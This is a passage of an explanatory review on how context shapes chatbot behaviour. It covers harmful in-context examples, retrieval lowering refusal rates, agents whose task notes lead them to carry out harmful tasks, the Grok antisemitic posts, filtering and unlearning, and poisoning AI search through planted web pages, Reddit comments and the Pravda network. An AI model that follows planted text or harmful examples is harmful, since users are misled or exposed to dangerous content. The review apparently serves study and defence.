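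The effect of text in the context can also depend on where it comes from. When the prompt called for the same behaviour to continue, Gemini followed harmful answers about equally whether they came from its own earlier replies or from a tool. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after financial advice in its own earlier replies, but less than 2% when the same advice came from a tool.

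The effect was absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, and smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model refused more often. This contradicts the simple version of the Bayesian formula, in which further examples always strengthen the persona. The formula leaves out the possibility that a long run of harmful examples is also evidence that something is wrong with the prompt.

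Prompting changed conduct with eight examples and fine-tuning with more than a thousand, which suggests that context is much more efficient. But these numbers don't measure the difference, because the experiments used different models and questions, and neither study gave one model the same examples both in a prompt and as training data. The effect of a harmful prompt can also be easy to reverse. When Liu and colleagues added a system message that marked the advice as untrusted evidence, misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to zero in all four versions of the test.

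### Harmless documents and harmful requests

Retrieval can change how a model responds to a harmful request from the user, although Liu and colleagues' results might suggest that retrieved documents are fairly safe, since they usually enter the prompt as evidence, not as examples of conduct.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five passages from Wikipedia that a keyword search had found. A separate model judged whether each response was unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave clearly more unsafe responses with retrieval. The table divides those responses according to whether the passages themselves contained harmful answers:

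| Model | Unsafe responses, no passages | With harmless passages | With harmful passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Harmful passages had a larger effect, but they were rare. The search returned only harmless passages for 94.7% of the questions, so for Llama 3 8B the overall rate was:

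(0.947 × 7.9) + (0.053 × 31.5) = 7.5 + 1.7 = 9.2%

About four-fifths of the model's unsafe responses followed harmless passages. Removing every harmful document from the collection would have prevented only a small part of the increase.

An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found that the model sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it used a passage about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added harmful information it had learned in training, even though the prompt told it to use only the passages. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to a task that looks like summarising sources. Even one passage changed some models' behaviour, and more passages generally made it worse.

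Gemma 7B appeared safer with retrieval only because it was bad at using the retrieved passages. It refused to answer 22.2% of harmless questions even though the passages contained the answers, and it probably failed to use the passages for harmful requests too.

### Agents that can search

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found a similar effect in agents that decide when to search. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with three to seven billion parameters, first alone and then with access to Wikipedia or the web. With retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85–89% on one test of harmful behaviour and from 75% to 57–68% on another. Access to search did not make one of the open models less safe on harmless requests.

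The paper also compares these agents with "uncensored" models, from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. It reports that agents built on ordinary models often behaved less safely than uncensored models without retrieval, mainly on tests of social bias. On tests of harmful requests, the uncensored models generally refused least.

Retrieving a single document lowered one Llama model's refusal rate, and retrieving more had little further effect. A better search also made little difference, although it found nearly three times as many relevant documents. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. But turning a model into an agent also gives it new instructions to search, collect results and answer. Yu's team acknowledges that these instructions may compete with the model's safety training, so the documents may not be the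 main cause. Adding safety instructions usually restored only some of the refusals.

### A test that separates the causes

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested five newer open models while controlling what the documents contained. They wrote harmful questions with answers in particular Wikipedia articles. Each model then received no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated harmless ones. The table shows how often a response correctly gave the harmful information:

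| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The researchers also had three safety classifiers judge whether the responses were harmful, since correctness doesn't measure harm. All five models gave the most harmful responses when the documents included the answer and the least harmful when the documents were unrelated. A longer prompt alone therefore doesn't make a model less safe. With documents on the same topic, three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe. Qwen refused one question without documents, but when given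 documents, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied it from what it had learned in training.

This confirms the danger of documents that contain harmful information, but only partly confirms An and colleagues' finding about harmless ones. The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. The questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* require particular facts that small models often can't recall, so without the right document a model may have nothing harmful to add. Many of the refusals with unrelated documents occurred because the information was missing, not because the request was dangerous. The classifiers also agreed with one another only moderately.

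None of the three studies tested the largest current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small increase suggests that strong safety training can carry over to retrieval, but one model from 2024 is limited evidence.

### Drift over many tasks

When an agent keeps notes on completed tasks and retrieves them for similar ones, its context reflects more and more of its own past. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models collect notes from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows how often four of the models carried out harmful tasks on the web. In the last column, the researchers replaced the notes with longer general instructions, so that the prompt was the same length:

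| Model | Before collecting notes | With notes | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The notes made the agents less safe even though they all came from harmless tasks. The last column shows that the extra length was not the cause. In the household tests, the rate rose soon after the agents began collecting notes and did not return to its original level. Retrieving more notes at a time also made the agents less safe.

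Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the notes describing how to complete tasks but never when to refuse one. Part of the increase has a less worrying cause. In up to 39% of the cases that became unsafe, depending on the model and test, the notes mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it succeeded at a task it had previously failed. When the agents also stored notes about refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but refused more harmless ones.

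There is less evidence about ordinary long conversations. Lu and colleagues (2026), cited by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, found that models can drift from their usual assistant persona even when nothing in the conversation is harmful, for example when it resembles therapy. The agent experiments make such drift more plausible, but notes from completed tasks are quite different from a user's messages, so the rates in the table can't be applied to conversations.

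### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic messages. xAI said that an update on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The update was active for 16 hours.

xAI blamed three of these instructions in particular, as the software developer Willison (2025) records. They told Grok to be blunt without worrying about offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. The company said that these lines caused Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values. They also caused it to reinforce views that users had already expressed in the same thread, including hate speech.

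If this account is right, the incident resembles Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the thread contained the harmful text and the instructions led Grok to imitate it. A later version of Grok was one of the models most affected in that experiment.

But the explanation comes from the company responsible, and other reports suggest that it is incomplete. BOOM's *Grok pulled offline, then reappears* says that Grok inserted antisemitic remarks without any prompting from users. Mirroring a hateful thread would not explain that. Experts quoted in PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* thought that both Grok's training and the material it drew on had probably contributed. CBS News reported that Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI removed the old instructions, but it said that it had also begun blocking hateful posts by Grok before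 they appeared, so any improvement afterwards doesn't show which cause mattered most.

A few days later, xAI described a related problem in Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web. It found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and could repeat that name as its answer. A search could therefore bring reports of the chatbot's earlier behaviour into its context. xAI said it had dealt with this by changing the prompts.

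## Information withheld from training but supplied in the prompt

Grok could repeat a name it had found on the web without having learned it in training. A search can also supply knowledge that a developer has deliberately kept out of the weights. Developers withhold text because it is dangerous, private or under copyright. They do this mainly through data filtering, which removes the text before training, and unlearning, which changes the weights of a finished model so that it can no longer recall the text.

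Removing information from the training data and then supplying it in the prompt allows an unusually clean comparison between training and context, because the researchers know what they removed.

### A model trained without one subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text on "dual-use" biology, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone to cause harm. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter had two steps:

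1. A program searched every document for terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, went straight into the training set.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and rejected those that it judged to be about the withheld subject. This took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document that the first had flagged.

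The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test that had four options per question. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it gave to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

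A model can score low on a closed-book test because its knowledge is suppressed rather than missing. Suppressed knowledge usually returns with a little more training, and safeguards added after pretraining generally fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the withheld subject. This fits the earlier evidence that models need many exposures to learn scattered facts.

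### The same questions with the answer in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues then built a test of 1,000 questions to compare the models' memory with their ability to read. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. Every question had to meet three conditions:

- It had one correct answer, which an expert would know without the abstract.
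- Someone without expertise would find it hard to answer without the abstract.
- The same person would find it trivial with the abstract.

The models answered the questions first closed-book, then open-book with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had kept them from learning the subject but had not impaired their ability to use a text about it, which they had learned from the rest of the training data.

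The questions were trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so a good score shows only that the model could find a stated answer in a short passage. It doesn't show that a filtered model could plan a project, notice an error in a source or combine several papers. The result is also limited to small models that had no instruction training and were weaker than other open models of their size.

Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, did reduce open-book scores. It is further training after pretraining that disrupts a model's hidden states whenever the model processes text on a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to give the answer even when it was in the prompt. But fine-tuning, even on harmless Wikipedia text, quickly undid circuit breaking when it was used alone, while the effect of filtering lasted longer. No combination of the two remained effective when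 the researchers tested fine-tuned models open-book.

### Why removing a concept leaves its parts

A year earlier, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had argued that this problem affects every method of removing knowledge. Their example is a model that knows six simple features of animals and three concepts made from them:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
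- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers, and removes the concept perfectly from its training data. The model can still use the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", because it needs them for permitted subjects. A user can define a tiger in the prompt, under any name, and the model can reason about it again. Removing those concepts as well would prevent this, but it would also impair the model's reasoning about zebras.

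Even perfect unlearning cannot keep a model from using the removed information, because a model that never trained on it can still use a definition supplied in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect such filters to have limits too, since the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

The paper presents no experiment to support its argument, which goes further than the open-book test, where the passage contained the whole answer. In the paper's scenario, the prompt supplies only a definition, and the model has to recall the rest from its weights. The tests of two-step questions showed that models often fail to combine facts from memory when they answer immediately. They do better when they can reason first, so the argument probably applies more strongly to current models than to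 the small ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

### When the model is supposed to use the text

It is often desirable for a model to be able to use private or copyrighted text in a prompt even when that text was withheld from training. A person may want a company to erase their records from a model's weights but still expect the model to help when they paste those records into a prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep this ability after unlearning.

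In one study, researchers applied six unlearning methods to models fine-tuned on profiles of invented authors, to make them forget 5% of the profile data. They then asked about the forgotten authors with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using the fact when it was in the prompt. In one case, the prompt included the fact that an author had grown up in Karachi. After unlearning by one method, Gemma-2B answered "Tokyo", and after another it produced meaningless fragments.

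So unlearning can block the use of supplied text after all, but as a side effect of damage. The methods penalise the model for producing certain content, and the penalty also affects its processing of that content when it appears in a prompt. Peng and colleagues counteracted this by adding a further term to the training loss:

λ · average of KL[ *p*_new(· | *q*, *c*) ‖ *p*_original(· | *q*, *c*) ]

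Here *q* is a question about a forgotten fact, *c* is a passage containing that fact, and λ weights the term. The term is zero when the new model, given the passage, makes the same predictions as the original model. The rest of the loss still trains the model to forget the fact when the passage is absent.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with three of the methods. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Ideally, answers score low when Qwen3-8B relies on memory and high when the prompt contains the fact.

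| Unlearning method | From memory | Fact in the prompt | From memory, with the added term | Fact in the prompt, with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (disrupts hidden states) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| NPO (penalises the original answers) | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| UNDIAL (trains towards altered probabilities) | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

With the added term, RMU came very close to the ideal. With NPO, the model also recalled slightly more from memory, so the term can weaken unlearning. Scores fell when the passage was noisy or contained conflicting statements, but they stayed well above those from ordinary unlearning. The tests covered only models with up to eight billion parameters.

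A company handling personal records would see the first row of the table as a failure, while one withholding dangerous knowledge would see it as a success. Developers therefore have to decide whether they want to stop a model from remembering information or from using it at all, because a method that is good for one aim can be bad for the other.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is a crude way to withhold a subject. An article about greenhouse farming may contain one sentence about disease, and the filter must either discard the article or keep the sentence. Models can learn from such short passages, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

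Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving related knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. One version of the method kept those tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

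Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. With medical tokens replaced in its training data, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams. Restoring medical ability by fine-tuning took much more text after filtering than after unlearning, 13 times as much for the largest model with tokens replaced.

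When these models answered open medical questions, they could repeat medical words from the question but almost always misused them. This suggests that supplying information in the prompt can only partly make up for withholding it from training. A passage that states the answer may be enough for a multiple-choice question, but a model with no background in medicine may be unable to apply the information. The medical exams were closed-book, so they don't show how much a textbook chapter in the prompt would make up for the missing background.

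Rathi and Radford also found that ignorance of a subject need not make a model harder to control. After identical training to refuse medical questions, the model with tokens replaced refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model can apparently learn to recognise a subject as unfamiliar and decline to discuss it. It might not decline if its prompt included a relevant document, since retrieval made many models in earlier experiments refuse less.

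### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered the training data of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company noticed the model became better at exploiting software flaws as this training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

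Moonshot also trained a version without the removal and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

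The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But without it the model's score would have been 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3's, and the removal prevented only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis also ranked the released model first among open-weight models on its cybersecurity tests, and that the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds.

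Moonshot attributes the remaining ability to better programming data in general. Someone who wants a model to repair software cannot remove its understanding of how software fails. The test also gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, so it could often work from those instead of recalling facts about security.

The small effect is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept whatever its predecessor had learned in pretraining. The two projects also withheld different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, and they note that it has worked poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. Skill at finding software flaws seems to fall between these two cases, because it requires some specialised facts and a lot of ordinary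 programming knowledge.

According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing the weights of a model better at hacking than any existing one. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba and Tencent have also released models with reduced offensive abilities.

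### What ignorance still protects once a model can search

In response to their own open-book result, O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with access to a search tool could use it without the model. Their questions support this argument, since a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. The argument is weaker when the sources are long or technical, or when the answer is spread over many documents. An agent that finds twenty papers, reads them and explains how they fit together gives its user much more than the search tool would. As models get better at this work, it becomes less reassuring that their sources are public.

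Filtering protects more when the information is hard to find. If a document is not online, a model that never trained on it can neither recite it nor find it through search. This matters most for large models, which can memorize rare facts that small ones never learn. Good text for retraining may also be scarce. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help, but they acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into collecting dangerous text relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

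A provider that runs a model on its own servers can also leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a database and connect that database only for trusted users, such as researchers at a known institute. The model must still understand text on the withheld subject well, so the provider would want something like Peng and colleagues' method and would have to avoid circuit breaking. This doesn't stop other users from pasting in text they found elsewhere, so the provider would still need to check prompts and answers. It offers no protection for models with open weights, because whoever runs the model decides what goes into its context.

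A near-chance closed-book score is evidence that a model cannot state certain facts from memory. If the score stays near chance after fine-tuning, it is also evidence that the facts are hard to put back into the weights, at least up to the amount of training tested. Neither result is evidence that a chatbot built on the model cannot supply those facts. Whether it can depends on which documents it can reach, how well it can use them and what the provider does to block the answer.

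## How a single web page can change a chatbot's answers

A chatbot with web search can read a page within hours of its publication, long before any developer trains a model on it. Anyone can publish such a page, including people who want the chatbot to repeat something false.

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried this with a harmless lie. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes how he spent about 20 minutes putting a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, praising his own talent. By the next day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim. According to Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian report on the BBC's follow-up, the BBC also found people using the same trick to play down the health risks of supplements and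 to influence Google's AI answers about retirement savings.

Germain's test used one page on one topic, so it doesn't show how often such pages succeed. The claim almost certainly reached the chatbots through search, because no company trains and releases a new model overnight.

### Invented topics on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a much larger test at Fudan University. They tested ten AI search tools: ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity, one they call "Google AI", and six Chinese tools, including Doubao and DeepSeek. In April 2026 they used ordinary accounts to publish 27 articles on nine public websites. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* lists the three topics: a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a fictional keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior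 programmers within five years.

Each article contained invented names, phrases or numbers. The researchers first checked that these details did not already appear in the tools' answers or in web searches. They then put the same five questions about each topic to every tool, every day for a week. The table counts answers from the day a tool first cited one of the articles:

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
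|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 66 |
| Fictional keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 | 4 |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 | 3 |

Over the week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. The two rates can differ because a tool may link to a page without using its content. After its first citation of the fictional concept, Grok linked to an article in 30 of 32 answers and repeated an invented detail in 17. Perplexity linked to an article in 13 of 35 answers and never repeated an invented detail.

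The programmer articles probably did badly because the tools could draw on plenty of existing discussion. The keyboard result is harder to explain, since the keyboard existed only in the researchers' articles. The questions about it covered suitability, comparisons and whether to buy, so pages about real keyboards may have competed with the planted ones. Liu and colleagues changed the topic, the amount of existing material and the kind of question at once, and they don't claim to know which mattered.

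They tried ten more invented topics, including products, places and food. At least one tool cited or repeated the planted material for nine of them, and 28.8% of 2,100 answers contained an invented detail. The first result was therefore not limited to the Cactus Gravity Protocol.

Doubao cited the fictional concept the day after publication, while ChatGPT and Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, took three to five days. The researchers deleted all the articles after eleven days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted pages four days later, when the test ended. Cached copies or a slow index could explain this.

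Companies already sell this kind of influence. The researchers paid one to promote a research topic they had invented. Within an hour of the company finishing the job, Doubao cited one of the company's posts in an answer and repeated the invented details. The researchers present this as a single confirmed case, not as a success rate.

### Planted comments in research reports

Many websites let users comment on existing pages, so someone can publish a false claim without creating a new page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied how this affects deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Three open-source agents retrieved 17–23% of their pages from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where users write much of the text.

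The Cornell Tech researchers left the web itself unchanged. When an agent retrieved a chosen page, their software added a short recommendation for something fictional before the agent read it. In one run, the agent then recommended Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant in Austin that does not exist, and cited a Reddit thread as its source. The table shows the results when the software altered one page per topic:

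| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the planted text | Reports naming the fictional item, when it did | Reports naming it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

News reports, including Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026), mostly quoted figures from the middle column. The last column better reflects how often someone asking about these topics would see the fictional item.

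The planted text almost never reached the agents on supplements for weight loss and muscle growth, because they rarely retrieved the same user-written page for different questions. On cryptocurrency it did reach them, but they named the invented currency in at most 30% of those reports, and STORM never did, compared with 45–100% for alternatives to a roadside-assistance club. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown breakdown service, but they did not test this.

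The risk for supplements was no longer low when they used a more varied set of 460 questions, mostly about substances that US regulators have not approved. One of the agents received the planted text in 21.5% of runs and named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers have been spamming a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence AI answers.

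The simulation did not account for the chance that moderators might delete a real comment or that a search engine might not index it. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Testing the commercial agents would have meant publishing false material, so the researchers only counted those agents' citations. User-written sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's, which suggests that exposure depends heavily on how a company selects its sources.

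### Data voids

Germain's topic was easy to dominate. Gizmodo notes that Google's data showed practically no searches for it, and presumably few other pages ranked journalists by their appetite for hot dogs. Researchers call a topic with few reliable pages a data void, a term that Golebiewski and Boyd applied to search engines in 2019. A search on such a topic still returns whatever matches best, so one page can supply nearly everything the model reads about the question, and the model probably learned nothing in training that contradicts it. The wholesaler's refund memo works for the same reason, since no other document in the company's collection names Ines Novak.

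When little else has been written about a topic, one or two documents can be enough to shape a chatbot's answers. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, uploaded two fake papers about "bixonimania", an invented skin condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that chatbots were describing it as real within weeks. According to ThePrint, Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, although one of the papers stated that it was made up.

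A web page can mislead a chatbot even when nobody intends to deceive. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* describes how Perplexity reported a "Perspectives" update to Google's search rankings in September 2025, though there had been no such update. Both of Perplexity's sources were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs, and other sites had copied the story. A chatbot could then find several pages that agreed with one another, but their agreement was not evidence of an update because they all repeated the same invention.

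Data voids do not explain every success. The question about junior programmers already had plenty of coverage, but three tools still cited the planted articles on it.

### Telling training from retrieval

When a chatbot repeats a false claim, the claim may come from the model's weights or from a page it has just retrieved. Removing that page from the search results will not help if the claim is in the weights.

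If a claim first appeared after a model's training ended, the model cannot have learned it in training, which is why tests with newly invented topics are so informative. These tests become less informative as the topics age. For example, a model trained in 2026 could have learned about bixonimania from papers and articles published in 2024.

For older claims, a tester can ask the same question with search turned off. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) uses this method to check what the models behind several search tools learned in training. If the false answer disappears without search, retrieval probably supplied it. If it remains, the model can produce it from its weights, though the wording of the question may also have suggested it.

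Links in an answer are weaker evidence. The same paper found that every page ChatGPT cited was one that its own search had retrieved, so a link shows that search was involved. But the Fudan results include many answers that linked to a page without repeating its invented details, and a tool can use a page without linking to it. Removing a page from the web and asking again is also unreliable, at least for the first few days, because of the delay seen with Doubao.

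### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, argued that the network's real audience was chatbots rather than people, and called this "LLM grooming". The project's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes LLM grooming as a corruption of the models themselves.

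A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy took this as a sign that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data, but NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), referred to their "retrieved data". The share of false answers cannot show whether the claims came from training data or retrieval.

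Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a far lower figure. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 8% linked to the Pravda network. Most of the answers that linked to the network described the claims as unverified or connected them to known disinformation.

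The choice of questions explains little of the gap between 33% and 5%. Five of the 13 prompts in the Harvard journal's study came from NewsGuard's report, and five more were just as narrow, closely following particular Pravda stories. Even if all 21 false answers came from those ten prompts, they would make up only 6.6% of the 320 answers to them. The two audits also tested different sets of chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard's 33% includes some answers that had identified the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, so outsiders can't tell how much this mattered. Neither percentage is an estimate of what ordinary users see, and the Harvard journal's study has its own weakness because its 416 answers come from so few prompts.

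Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, not grooming, explain the links to Pravda. All 34 answers with such links came from the ten narrow prompts, not the three about widely debunked claims. This is good evidence that chatbots retrieve Pravda pages when hardly anyone else has written about the subject.

It is much weaker evidence about training, because a claim that a model learned in training comes without a link. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so most of the 21 false answers had another basis. The chatbot could have drawn on its weights or on a page it didn't cite, or repeated what the prompt implied. The researchers used the chatbots' public web interfaces, where trained knowledge and search can both contribute to an answer. Turning search off and rerunning the prompts that led to false answers would have helped to separate the two.

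The choice between grooming and data voids also confuses whether someone acted deliberately with how the claim reached the chatbot. Germain deliberately filled a data void, and his page influenced chatbots through search. A propaganda network could do the same, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. The two audits don't establish whether Pravda has influenced any model's weights. Its 3.6 million articles could supply the repetition needed to influence a model through training, but this shows only that such influence is plausible.

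### How the companies responded

On 15 May 2026 Google stated that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in Google Search. It began enforcing this in a spam update the following month, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Google called the new wording a clarification, saying it had long applied its spam protections to its AI features. The BBC found people still using the same techniques after the change.

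Nobody has properly measured whether the policy has helped. The Fudan tests ended before it came into force, and nobody appears to have repeated them since. The policy also applies only to Google Search. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (August 2026) reported that a Reddit group had once got the AI summary of DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

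Enforcement is difficult when the false text is a comment in a genuine discussion, because the page as a whole isn't spam. The volume of new material is another problem. *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google gave this volume as the reason for issuing so many spam updates in 2026, and said it now uses AI to catch more spam.

Other companies have mostly answered in general terms. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten search providers, and six, including those behind ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, acknowledged the report and said they would take it into account. OpenAI, when asked about bixonimania, said its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. Reddit responded to the Cornell study by pointing to its existing defences against bots and coordinated campaigns, according to Point.md's Russian-language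 report *Обмануть ChatGPT можно короткой фразой c Reddit*.

Ignoring user-written sites would keep comments planted there from affecting a chatbot's answers. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still think this defence loses valuable information, because it excludes the first-hand experience that people post on forums. The score would barely reflect that loss, since it mainly measures how well the model writes.

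A milder option is to warn the reader. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines label questions that fall into a data void and pass the label on to chatbots. Liu and colleagues propose flagging answers whose sources are unusually recent or come from very few sites. Neither team has tested its proposal. Both warnings would clearly have suited a page about hot dogs that was one day old and had almost no competition.

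## Testing the deployed system and not only the model

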